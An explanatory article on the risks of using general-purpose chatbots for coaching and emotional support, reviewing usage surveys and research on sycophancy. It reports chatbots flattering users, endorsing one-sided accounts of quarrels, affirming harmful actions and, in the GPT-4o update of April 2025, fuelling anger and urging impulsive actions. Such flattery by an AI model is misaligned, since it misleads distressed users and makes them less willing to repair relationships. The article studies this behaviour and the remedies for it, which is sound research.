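# Risks of using general-purpose chatbots for personal coaching or emotional support without a professional

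## How people use general chatbots for coaching and support, and what a professional does

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in text or speech. Chatbots became everyday tools after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and more than a billion people now use it, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). They use it mostly for practical guidance, writing and looking things up. Some also talk to it about their career plans, stress, marriages and grief, and usually no coach, counsellor or clinician reads these conversations.

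Researchers and clinicians worry about people using chatbots this way. A chatbot may agree with the user more than the facts warrant. It has only the user's account, and it can pass over signs of danger or illness that a clinician would ask about. Over many exchanges, it may strengthen a harmful belief or replace friends and family. But most users say the conversations help them, and many had nobody else to talk to at that hour or price.

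### General-purpose, purpose-built and companion chatbots

ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are general-purpose chatbots, meaning that their makers sell them for all kinds of tasks and did not design or test them as a health or coaching service. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" in much the same sense, for systems that can do a wide variety of tasks in different contexts.

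Purpose-built chatbots, such as Woebot and Wysa, are designed specifically for mental health support or coaching. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) describes them as offering psychological support, education, symptom monitoring and evidence-based self-help strategies. Some also have an escalation route, which passes users in danger to a human service. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, play a friend, a lover or a fictional figure, and customers use them for the relationship itself.

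The early purpose-built chatbots followed scripted decision trees. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) reports that these programs reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in randomised trials, but that users found them rigid and impersonal. Users have since moved to general-purpose chatbots. Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed 276 members of the Belgian public who talk to chatbots about their mental health; 87% used ChatGPT, 2.5% used Replika, and nobody named Woebot or Wysa, though neither is available in Dutch. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, a study of emotional support from chatbots, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) invited users of both purpose-built and general-purpose chatbots, and all 18 Americans they recruited used general-purpose ones. A good trial result for Woebot is therefore weak evidence about the chatbots most people use.

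### How a chatbot produces a reply

A general chatbot runs on a large language model, which takes in text and computes how likely each possible word fragment is to come next. The software picks one of the likely fragments, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Training sets these probabilities. The model is first trained to predict the next fragment across an enormous body of writing. In preference training, the developer then adjusts the model towards replies that people, or a model standing in for them, rate higher. Many current models also write out intermediate working before the reply that the user reads.

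No one checks the user's story during this process. Even a chatbot with web search, which can look up the dose of a drug, can't find out what the husband said.

For each turn (one user message and the chatbot's reply), the software sends the model the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and sometimes material from earlier conversations. This text has a maximum length, called the context window. When a conversation outgrows it, the software has to drop or condense something, usually the oldest part. Earlier conversations are included only through a memory feature, which stores short notes about the user or searches old chats for passages that look relevant. Users can typically switch memory off or delete a chat, and the next conversation then starts blank. If someone mentions an overdose in March and asks for help with sleep in June, the model receives the information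 about the overdose only if memory is on and the feature saved a note about it or finds it in a search.

Most of these conversations are also text only. In the Belgian public sample, 90% only ever typed, so the model could not see their faces or hear their tone of voice. In an ordinary chat, the chatbot only responds to messages, so it does not check in if the user goes quiet.

### How a conversation slides from coaching to treatment

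Coaching helps a person who is broadly well to set and reach goals, at work or in habits such as exercise and study. Emotional support means listening, comforting and helping someone think through distress. Treatment is care for an illness such as depression, from someone qualified to recognise it and accountable for the care. Human services separate the three through different appointments, job titles and fees, while a chatbot user can seek all of them in the same chat window.

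In an invented but ordinary case, a man who keeps missing deadlines asks a chatbot to plan his working week, and it proposes blocks of time. A few turns later he mentions that he hasn't been able to concentrate since his wife left, and they discuss the separation. Towards midnight he writes that he sleeps three hours a night and doesn't see the point of going on, and he asks what he should do. The conversation has moved from coaching to a question for a clinician, though he never decided to seek treatment.

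Vecchione and colleagues heard similar accounts from the participants they interviewed, eight of whom also kept a diary for four weeks. Most had started using chatbots for work, study or planning and moved on to relationships, venting and even self-diagnosis. The researchers call this relational drift. One participant noticed it only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Since the team recruited people who already used chatbots for support, the study can show how they came to do so, but not what fraction of people who start with tasks such as drafting emails later turn to chatbots for support.

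Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger set of records. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, they persuaded 300 heavy users in the United States and four European countries to request their complete ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them, which yielded about 825,000 turns. Between the period of GPT-3.5 and that of its successor, GPT-4o, the share of conversations about mental health rose by 19% and the share about health by 33%, while the share about programming fell by half. The chatbot's replies may encourage some of this use. They often close with a question or an offer to go further, and the share of conversations in which the user took up at least one such suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Conversations also got longer in some uses, which gave users more offers to accept, so the rise may not be entirely due to users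 accepting them more readily.

### How many people do this

Estimates of the share of adults who use AI for emotional support or companionship range from a tenth to a third, mostly because surveys ask different questions. In the UK, a census-representative survey of 2,028 people found that 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction within the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the United States, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*, and one in ten said they use chatbots for emotional support. Among adults under 30, one in five did, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

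Within days of that survey, the health research group KFF (2026) surveyed 1,343 American adults and found a higher figure, with 16% having used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, and 28% of those aged 18 to 29. KFF's question also covered looking up symptoms and comparing treatments. Only 9% of adults had talked through personal concerns with a chatbot as if with a companion, which is close to the one in ten above.

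The best figures on young people come from two American surveys by one team at RAND, a research institute. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among Adolescents* (2025) reported that 13.1% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous. In the team's second survey, of 1,009 people in November 2025, the share was 19.2% (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 2026). About as many (19.8%) had received professional counselling, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026).

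The increase between the two surveys appears to have come almost entirely from people who seek advice less than once a month. HealthDay's *13 Percent of U.S. Teens, Young Adults Use Generative AI* reports that 65.5% of users in the first survey sought such advice at least monthly. In the second survey, 42.8% did. Monthly users therefore made up about 8.6% of all young people in the first survey and 8.2% in the second. Some of the increase may also come from wording, since RAND's description of the second survey adds feeling "stressed" to the list.

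Nearly all of these young users found the advice somewhat or very helpful (92.7% in the first survey and 91.7% in the second). Of the 112 users in the first survey, 73 chose "somewhat helpful", 31 "very helpful" and 8 "not helpful". Similarly, among adults in KFF's survey who got mental health information from AI, 85% were at least somewhat satisfied with it and 27% were very satisfied. RAND's researchers warn that such ratings may reflect flattery more than good guidance. The ratings also don't show how users would have felt after a walk or a call to a friend.

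People are much more doubtful about whether chatbots help others. In June 2026, 39% of American adults said chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said the reverse, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) reports that 49% of adults under 30, the heaviest users, said chatbots do more to hurt. In the Belgian survey, the same split appeared within one group. Just over half of the 73 psychology students found their own conversations helpful, but only 18% would recommend them.

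### Why shares of users and shares of conversations differ

Company data, however, seem to show that only a small share of chatbot use is for coaching or support. For the study behind OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million conversations and found that just 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* uses that figure to dismiss the idea of AI as therapist as a myth. Anthropic found that personal guidance, a broader category, made up roughly 6% of Claude conversations in spring 2026.

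Estimates based on users and estimates based on messages can differ widely and both be right. Suppose 100 people send 200 messages each in a month, and 20 of them each spend 15 messages on a personal problem. Then 20% of the users have sought support, but only 1.5% of the messages were about it. A survey that asks about a whole year widens the gap further, since someone who sought support on a single night would answer yes.

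OpenAI's study classified health, fitness and self-care as practical guidance, so a request for help getting back to the gym after a divorce might not count as personal reflection. Even 1.9% of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day in 2025 is about 47 million messages, and OpenAI estimates that over a million users discuss suicide each week.

These data contradict a popular claim, repeated in Santa Clara University's *Can AI really care?*, that therapy and companionship were the most common reason Americans used ChatGPT in 2025. The ranking behind that claim came from posts on online forums, where people are far more likely to write about a chatbot helping them through a breakup than about a recipe it gave them.

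Karnam and colleagues found that by mid-2025 nearly 70% of their participants treated ChatGPT as a companion in at least one turn a month, but such turns made up about 9% of the average participant's total. Much of this companion use was role-play, and only about a quarter concerned mental health.

Those numbers depend on labels from GPT-4o, which the researchers used to sort the 825,000 turns because there were too many for people to read. Tests of chatbots use a similar method, the automated grader, which is a language model that scores a chatbot's replies against written criteria, such as whether the reply asked if the user was safe. Graders need to be checked against outside evidence. The AI Security Institute, for instance, used two grading models to score AI-written laboratory protocols from 1 to 10, and then had some of the protocols tried in a real laboratory. Karnam and colleagues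 compared their model's labels with human labels for 50 conversations. The model's labels for whether ChatGPT was acting as assistant, advisor or companion matched the human labels 72% of the time.

Errors on that scale may partly cancel in an average, but they can badly distort a count of people with "at least one" such turn. If the model wrongly marks 2 turns in 100 as companionship, and the mistakes fall at random, a user with 100 turns a month has an 87% chance of at least one false mark. The 9% is therefore the more reliable figure.

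### The reasons users give

In nearly every sample, availability is the most common reason people give for using chatbots for support. In the Belgian public sample, 70% cited constant availability, 52% said they felt well supported, 38% found a chatbot easier to talk to than a person, 38% already used chatbots for everything, 33% mentioned that it was free or cheaper than professional care, and 26% mentioned anonymity. Students cited anonymity more often (33%) and cost less often (19%).

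KFF asked people why they used AI for physical or mental health. Wanting quick information or support was a major reason for 65% of users, and wanting to look things up privately was a major reason for 36%. About one in five cited the cost of a provider, and about as many cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% cited not having a regular provider or not being able to get an appointment. Uninsured adults were more likely than insured adults to have used AI for mental health (30% against 14%).

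One participant in Vecchione and colleagues' interviews could not pay $200 for a session and found even a therapy platform's reduced rate too expensive; a chatbot subscription costs about $20 a month. Others had friends but were reluctant to turn to them. "You still don't want to be a burden," one said. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found in Reddit discussions the same wish to avoid burdening anyone, along with relief at not being judged.

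Some of these users also have a therapist. In the Belgian public sample, 42% were in psychological treatment at the time and another 40% had been before, though an appeal for volunteers on this subject probably attracts such people. In the nationally representative American youth survey, those who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician had nearly twice the odds of using a chatbot for advice. Therapists often don't know about the chatbot use. Of the Belgians in treatment, 64% had not told their therapist, and 63% of the young American users had told nobody. KFF found that 42% of adults who used AI for mental health later followed up with a mental health professional.

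"Without a professional" covers two situations. Some users have no professional to go to and may have no other support. Others have a professional who never hears about the conversations and may be working towards something quite different from what the chatbot advises.

### What a professional does

A professional here means a trained coach, counsellor, therapist or clinician who works under a code of practice. Their methods vary widely, and a coach does much less clinical work than a psychiatrist, but good practice follows a recognisable sequence. Suppose the man with the missed deadlines had gone to a counsellor.

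1. She agrees the purpose with him. They settle what he wants from the sessions, what she can offer, and in which circumstances she would have to break confidentiality.
2. She asks about his history: when the trouble began, how he sleeps, what he drinks, which medicines he takes, whether this has happened before and who is at home. He came to talk about deadlines and would probably not have volunteered most of it.
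3. She forms an explanation and tests it. Bad planning, grief, depression and an underactive thyroid can all produce missed deadlines. If planning is the problem, he should have been missing them before his wife left, so she asks about that, and changes her mind if the answer doesn't fit.
4. She checks for danger. When he says he doesn't see the point of going on, she asks directly whether he is thinking of suicide, whether he has a plan and the means, and what has stopped him so far.
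5. She keeps notes, so that what he said in March is in front of her in June.
6. She refers him on when he needs something she can't provide, to a family doctor for the thyroid test or to a crisis team that night.
7. She follows up. At the next appointment she asks what happened, and if he doesn't turn up she tries to find out why.
8. She takes the case to supervision, the regular practice of discussing cases with a more experienced colleague, who may notice something she missed.

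A coach who heard the same remark would not diagnose him but should still stop discussing time blocks, ask whether he is safe and get him to someone qualified.

Professionals also make mistakes. They forget to ask questions, stick to their first explanation, and misjudge who is at risk of suicide. Some clients get worse in therapy, and a few are exploited by their therapist. In many countries anyone can use the title of coach without training or a code of conduct. Real sessions follow the sequence above unevenly, and a fair comparison is between the chatbot and the help a person could actually have got. Vecchione and colleagues cite an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health services in the United States, and the man with the missed deadlines would get none of the eight steps while he waited.

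## Why chatbots agree too readily, and how that affects the people they advise

A Reddit user described a quarrel with a colleague to ChatGPT, which agreed with every suspicion and praised the user's bravery in raising the matter. The user later decided that they had read too much into things and that following the advice would have escalated an imaginary conflict. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) includes this account from Reddit discussions in the second half of 2025. Only people who notice a chatbot's flattery post about it, so their posts illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

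Sycophancy is researchers' term for a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts warrant. Many users are right, and agreeing with them isn't sycophantic. A chatbot can also accept one part of a message without accepting the rest. If a user complains about a colleague, "That sounds painful" accepts a feeling, which is nearly always safe. "He disrespected you" accepts an account of events that the chatbot can't check, and "you should report him" endorses an action based on that account. A counsellor would readily say that it sounds painful, but would ask many questions before agreeing that the colleague was at fault.

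### How preference training rewards agreement

Much of the explanation lies in preference training. Raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a separate program that gives each reply a score. The scores have to predict the choices, usually by a formula known as the Bradley-Terry rule:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

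Here rA and rB are the scores of the two replies. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's score rises further above B's.

Suppose a user is wrong about something, and raters prefer a reply that agrees with the user over one that corrects them 60% of the time. The odds are then 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the rule requires the agreeing reply to score ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher than the correcting one.

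The developer next trains the chatbot to earn high scores, minus a penalty for straying from the original model. The penalty keeps the chatbot from producing odd text that happens to score well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the known solution to this problem, in which the ideal chatbot gives each reply its original probability times exp(r/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here r is the reply's score and λ is the weight of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, the odds of agreeing rather than correcting grow by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that agreed with mistaken users 10% of the time before this training would agree about 87% of the time after it.

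No rater asked for that, and 40% of their choices favoured the correction. With a penalty weight of 1, the same model would go from agreeing 10% of the time to only 14%, so the result depends on how hard the developer optimises as well as on what raters like. If raters instead preferred the correction 60% of the time, training with the original penalty weight would divide the odds of agreeing by 58.

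Real training only approximates this formula, and real replies don't fall into just two kinds. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that sycophancy rises when agreeing replies are over-represented among the high-scoring ones. In their experiments, agreeing replies often scored higher, and the score gaps predicted whether a chatbot would shift towards or away from agreement.

They also show that training has little agreement to amplify when the original model is confident that the user is wrong. If it would agree with an error once in 10,000 replies, a 58-fold increase still leaves agreement below 1%. This may help explain why a chatbot can hold firm on the capital of France but give way on whether a colleague was rude, since it has no firm knowledge about the colleague.

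### Whether raters really favour agreement

The illustration assumed that raters lean towards agreement. An earlier analysis, summarised in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's views. But raters may prefer an agreeing reply because the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to separate this reason from a preference for agreement itself. They used an automated grader on three public datasets of human preferences to judge how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched the majority view of human labellers on 92% of 299 test items.

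| Collection | Who chose | Chosen reply more agreeable | Chosen reply less agreeable | More agreeable, ties left out | Margin for agreement when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | 59% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 59% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52% | −2.3 points |

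The figure for two of the collections is 59%, close to the 60% in the worked case. However, the preference for agreement was often just as strong when the user's claim was valid, and rewarding agreement in those cases does no harm in itself. The risk is that the model learns to agree whether or not the claim is valid.

The last column bears most directly on personal advice, and its figures vary widely. The pull towards agreement is strong in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the reply they like. Annotators for Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, leaned slightly against agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues are therefore right to reject the idea that people always reward flattery. But chatbot companies that learn from their own users' votes still have a problem, because those votes are much more like Chatbot Arena's.

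They identify two further sources of sycophancy. Developers often replace human raters with a model that scores replies against written criteria, and criteria such as "supportiveness" can reward giving in to the user. When the team trained a small model against criteria that emphasised such values, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than a model trained against criteria that played them down. The effect was modest, and the team had picked the values most likely to produce it. Among values picked at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

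Personal information had the larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by almost 7 percentage points. Memory features may have a similar effect. A note about a user's past overdose makes a chatbot safer, but such notes may also make it more likely to side with the user.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how its users' ratings helped make one of its models more flattering. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In response, OpenAI changed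 the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, and altered how the model used memory and fresher data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift. Because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, nobody can say how much the ratings contributed.

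The failure of OpenAI's review process is better documented. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

A trial that asks users whether they like a chatbot can't detect a fault that users like. People also press thumbs-up moments after reading a reply, before they have acted on advice to confront a colleague or send a letter. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block releases over behavioural faults even when user data look good. It also admitted that advice on deeply personal matters had not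 been a primary focus of its safety work, because fewer people had used the chatbot that way a year earlier.

### Training a model to be warmer

Sycophancy can also arise without any raters. Many developers want their chatbots to sound kind, and *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested how that affects accuracy. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to rewrite about 3,700 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

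The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average than that of the original models. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad. In the researchers' example, a user who has been feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model explains that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm one offers sympathy and says the user is right.

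Because further training of any kind can damage a model, the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold versions did about as well as the original models, and in places better, which points to warmth as the cause. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues mainly tested the models on questions with known answers, because only those allow a clean count of errors. A question about a marriage has no such answer, and the researchers report only early evidence that the warm models also over-affirm users who ask for personal advice. Commercial developers may combine kindness with accuracy better than this experiment did. Good therapists do both, and the researchers suggest training models on examples of therapists disagreeing warmly but honestly. Still,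 the accuracy gap widened most when users expressed sadness, and sad users are a large part of the audience for emotional support.

### How often it happens in real conversations

Anthropic is one of the few companies to have published figures on sycophancy in its own users' conversations. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), its researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 38,000 in which someone asked what they should do in their own life. An automated grader then checked these for signs of sycophancy, such as dropping a position when challenged or praising an idea more than it deserved.

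It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations. The share was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Typical failures included agreeing outright that the other person was in the wrong and helping a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

Claude was also more likely to be sycophantic when users argued with it, doing so in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic suggests that this helps explain the high rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships, where users pushed back more often (21% of conversations, against an average of 15% in other areas). But if pushback were the only difference, the rate for relationships would be about 11%, and it was 25%. Something else about these conversations must matter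 more, perhaps that the user describes someone who isn't there to object.

All of these figures come from Claude Sonnet 4.5 grading other Claude models, and the company's staff checked only a small subset of its verdicts by hand. The grader may well miss habits it shares with those models, in which case 9% would be too low. It may also mark down kindness that a counsellor would approve of. Patterns within the data, such as the gap between relationships and other subjects, are more trustworthy than the overall level, because the grader's errors would have to differ by subject to produce them.

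### Chatbots compared with human advisers

The most prominent study of sycophancy in personal advice is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues first compared 11 models with people, then ran three experiments on how a chatbot's agreement affects the people who receive it.

For the comparison they used three sets of messages:

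- 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, each with an answer from a professional columnist or a Reddit user.
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. In all 2,000, the readers had ruled against the poster.
- 6,560 statements describing something potentially harmful, such as lying about having sent documents or forging a supervisor's signature.

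The measure was the share of replies that affirmed what the user had done or planned, among replies that took a clear position. On the advice questions, the models' rate was 48% higher than the human rate. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time, and on the harmful statements they affirmed the action 47% of the time. The much-quoted figure in the paper's summary, that AI affirmed users "49% more often" than humans, combines the comparisons with people.

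The gap is in percentage points, although that wording suggests a relative increase, as if humans affirmed 40 users in every 100 and chatbots about 60. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports in an appendix that, on the advice questions, humans affirmed 39% of the time and the models between 77% and 94%, with an average of 87%. The models therefore affirmed more than twice as often as humans. A relative figure would be meaningless for the Reddit posts, since the human rate is zero by design.

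The same appendix shows that the researchers excluded replies that took no clear position, which on the advice questions made up between 57% and 86% of each model's replies and 69% of the human ones. When those replies are included, the models explicitly affirmed the user in about 25% of cases on average and humans in about 12%. The ratio is still about two to one, but the gap shrinks from 48 percentage points to 13. Two of the smaller models affirmed the user about as often as people did.

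Humans and the models differed far more in how often they disapproved. Humans explicitly disapproved in 19% of all their answers and the models in about 3%, so by this measure the chatbots' main fault was that they almost never told people they were wrong.

The result on the Reddit posts is striking but harder to interpret. One user had hung bags of rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. Readers ruled against the user, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". On average, the models sided with posters in almost exactly 50% of the cases where readers ruled against them, but picking verdicts by coin toss would also give 50%. To tell flattery from poor judgement, we would also need to know how often the models condemned posters whom the readers had cleared.

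The percentages also describe models that are now old. Between March and August 2025, the team tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven models that anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced theirs, and at least some newer models do better on the companies' own tests.

### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Results about people go out of date more slowly than results about models. In the first two experiments, 1,605 American participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole. In one dispute, a man tells his family that his wife is pregnant three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Each participant read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong.

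People who read the agreeing reply rated themselves 62% more in the right in one experiment and 43% more in the other than people who read the disapproving reply. They were also 28% and 21% less willing, respectively, to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the agreeing one.

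The third experiment is closer to real use. In it, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. People who talked to the agreeing version felt about 25% more in the right than those who talked to the other version, a difference of one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, a difference of half a point. These effects were smaller than those for imaginary conflicts, as one would expect, since people already had views about their own.

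Yet participants preferred the agreeing chatbot. They rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to return with similar questions. Its level of flattery was also realistic. GPT-4o and GPT-5, when given the same conversations to continue, endorsed the user at rates close to those of the agreeing chatbot.

Participants seemed not to notice when the chatbot agreed too readily. In their written comments, about as many described it as objective or unbiased when it agreed with them (7%) as when it didn't (8%). One reason may be that such replies can read like analysis, so a person looking for a neutral opinion could easily mistake them for one. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine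 desire" to understand the relationship.

Making the chatbot less friendly probably wouldn't help. In the experiment, warm, chatty replies affected people's judgement as much as plain ones did. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't reduce its influence on them. The result for tone is compatible with the finding that training models to be warm makes them less accurate, because that training can change what a chatbot says, whereas this experiment changed only the tone.

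### How far the experiments reach

The comparison lacked a neutral chatbot, which is an important gap. One version approved of the user, and the other was instructed to find the user's behaviour "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference in results could come from flattery making people more stubborn, criticism making them more contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

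A later study from an overlapping team did include a neutral chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,099 people. One conversation with an agreeing chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral chatbot. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so this doesn't overturn the *Science* result. But it suggests that a good part of the effect came from the critical chatbot moving people towards an apology. If so, a chatbot that disagrees with people can do some good.

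The evidence that people prefer agreement is stronger. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeing, one neutral and one challenging, and choose which to continue with. The agreeing chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Almost half of the participants chose a chatbot other than the agreeing one, which a company setting one default for everybody could easily overlook.

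Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions only minutes after a single chat. Someone who felt less like apologising then may still have apologised later, and others may have felt ready to apologise but never done it. The researchers chose fairly minor, ambiguous conflicts to avoid distressing anyone or damaging a real relationship. A user who returns to the same quarrel every evening for a month is also exposed to much more agreement than participants were in eight turns. The experiments show that agreement changes how people see their own conduct, at least compared with criticism, but they didn't measure how many friendships or marriages have suffered as a result.

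### Which humans to compare with, and when agreement is right

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the experiments showed a causal effect but questioned the human responses they used as a standard. Meng argued that top-rated comments and expert answers may not resemble what people say to each other in life, and that humans are also likely to be sycophantic (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng added that a less sycophantic chatbot might also seem less empathetic, so people it could help might stop using it.

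Cheng and colleagues answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human standard fits chatbots, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the conflict as their standard because users often see a chatbot that way. Their findings held when they replaced the Reddit verdicts with the judgements of paid online workers. They left open whether close friends would agree with the user more or less than strangers do.

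Meng has a point about Reddit. Strangers there have no reason to spare anyone's feelings, and a blunt verdict earns more votes than a careful one. A friend would often be gentler and might well take the user's side. But a friend also remembers past quarrels, will be around for the consequences, and may know the other person. A chatbot may favor the user as much as a friend would, while having as little information about the situation as a stranger.

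A stronger objection to counting agreement as a fault is that agreement is sometimes the right answer. Someone whose partner reads their messages and controls their money may ask whether they are overreacting, and they need to hear that they aren't. Depressed people often blame themselves for things they didn't cause. A chatbot that answered every such message by arguing the other side would do harm, yet it would score well on a measure that simply counts affirmations as faults. Cheng and colleagues themselves note that endorsing users in general advice may not always be harmful.

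This is why the grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built first checks whether the user's claim deserves agreement. It treats personal experience as a separate category, since outsiders can't verify or refute it. In private conflicts, though, the grader has the same problem as the chatbot, because it has only one side of the dispute over whether the partner is controlling or merely careful with money.

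### Remedies in training

If training produces sycophancy, it should also be able to reduce it, and the most direct evidence for this comes from Anthropic. After the guidance study, the company collected common ways that users push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to create fictional relationship problems. During training, Claude wrote two replies to each problem, and a second copy of Claude graded how well they fitted the company's written principles. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. It also improved on subjects that the new material didn't cover.

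The halving was measured in a stress test, so it doesn't mean that the rate in relationship conversations fell from 25% to 12.5%. Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier versions had given in, presented them to the new model as though it had written the earlier replies, and graded what it wrote next. This test is demanding because models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said. But choosing conversations where older models failed favours a newer model with different weaknesses. Anthropic also changed many other things between the two models and makes no claim about how much the new material contributed.

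Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the scores by subtracting a penalty from agreeing replies, just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. In the worked case, taking 0.41 off the agreeing reply's score would exactly offset the raters' bias toward agreement, and the model would keep agreeing with mistaken users 10% of the time. But to apply the penalty, a developer has to know when the user is mistaken, which is feasible for arithmetic or medicine and much harder for an argument between sisters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would intervene earlier, by recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where users need correction.

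Developers who train a chatbot to be less sycophantic can also make it too critical, and a needlessly harsh reply to someone in distress could be worse than a flattering one. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes another training method for personal advice and reports both how sycophantic the models remain and how over-critical they become, so that readers can see the trade-off.

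*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested six models on factual questions with a conflicting claim added, sometimes from the user and sometimes from a trustworthy source such as a textbook or an expert. The models that gave way less to users also gave way less to the textbook. When told to resist the user, the models became more stubborn in general rather than better at telling good reasons from bad.

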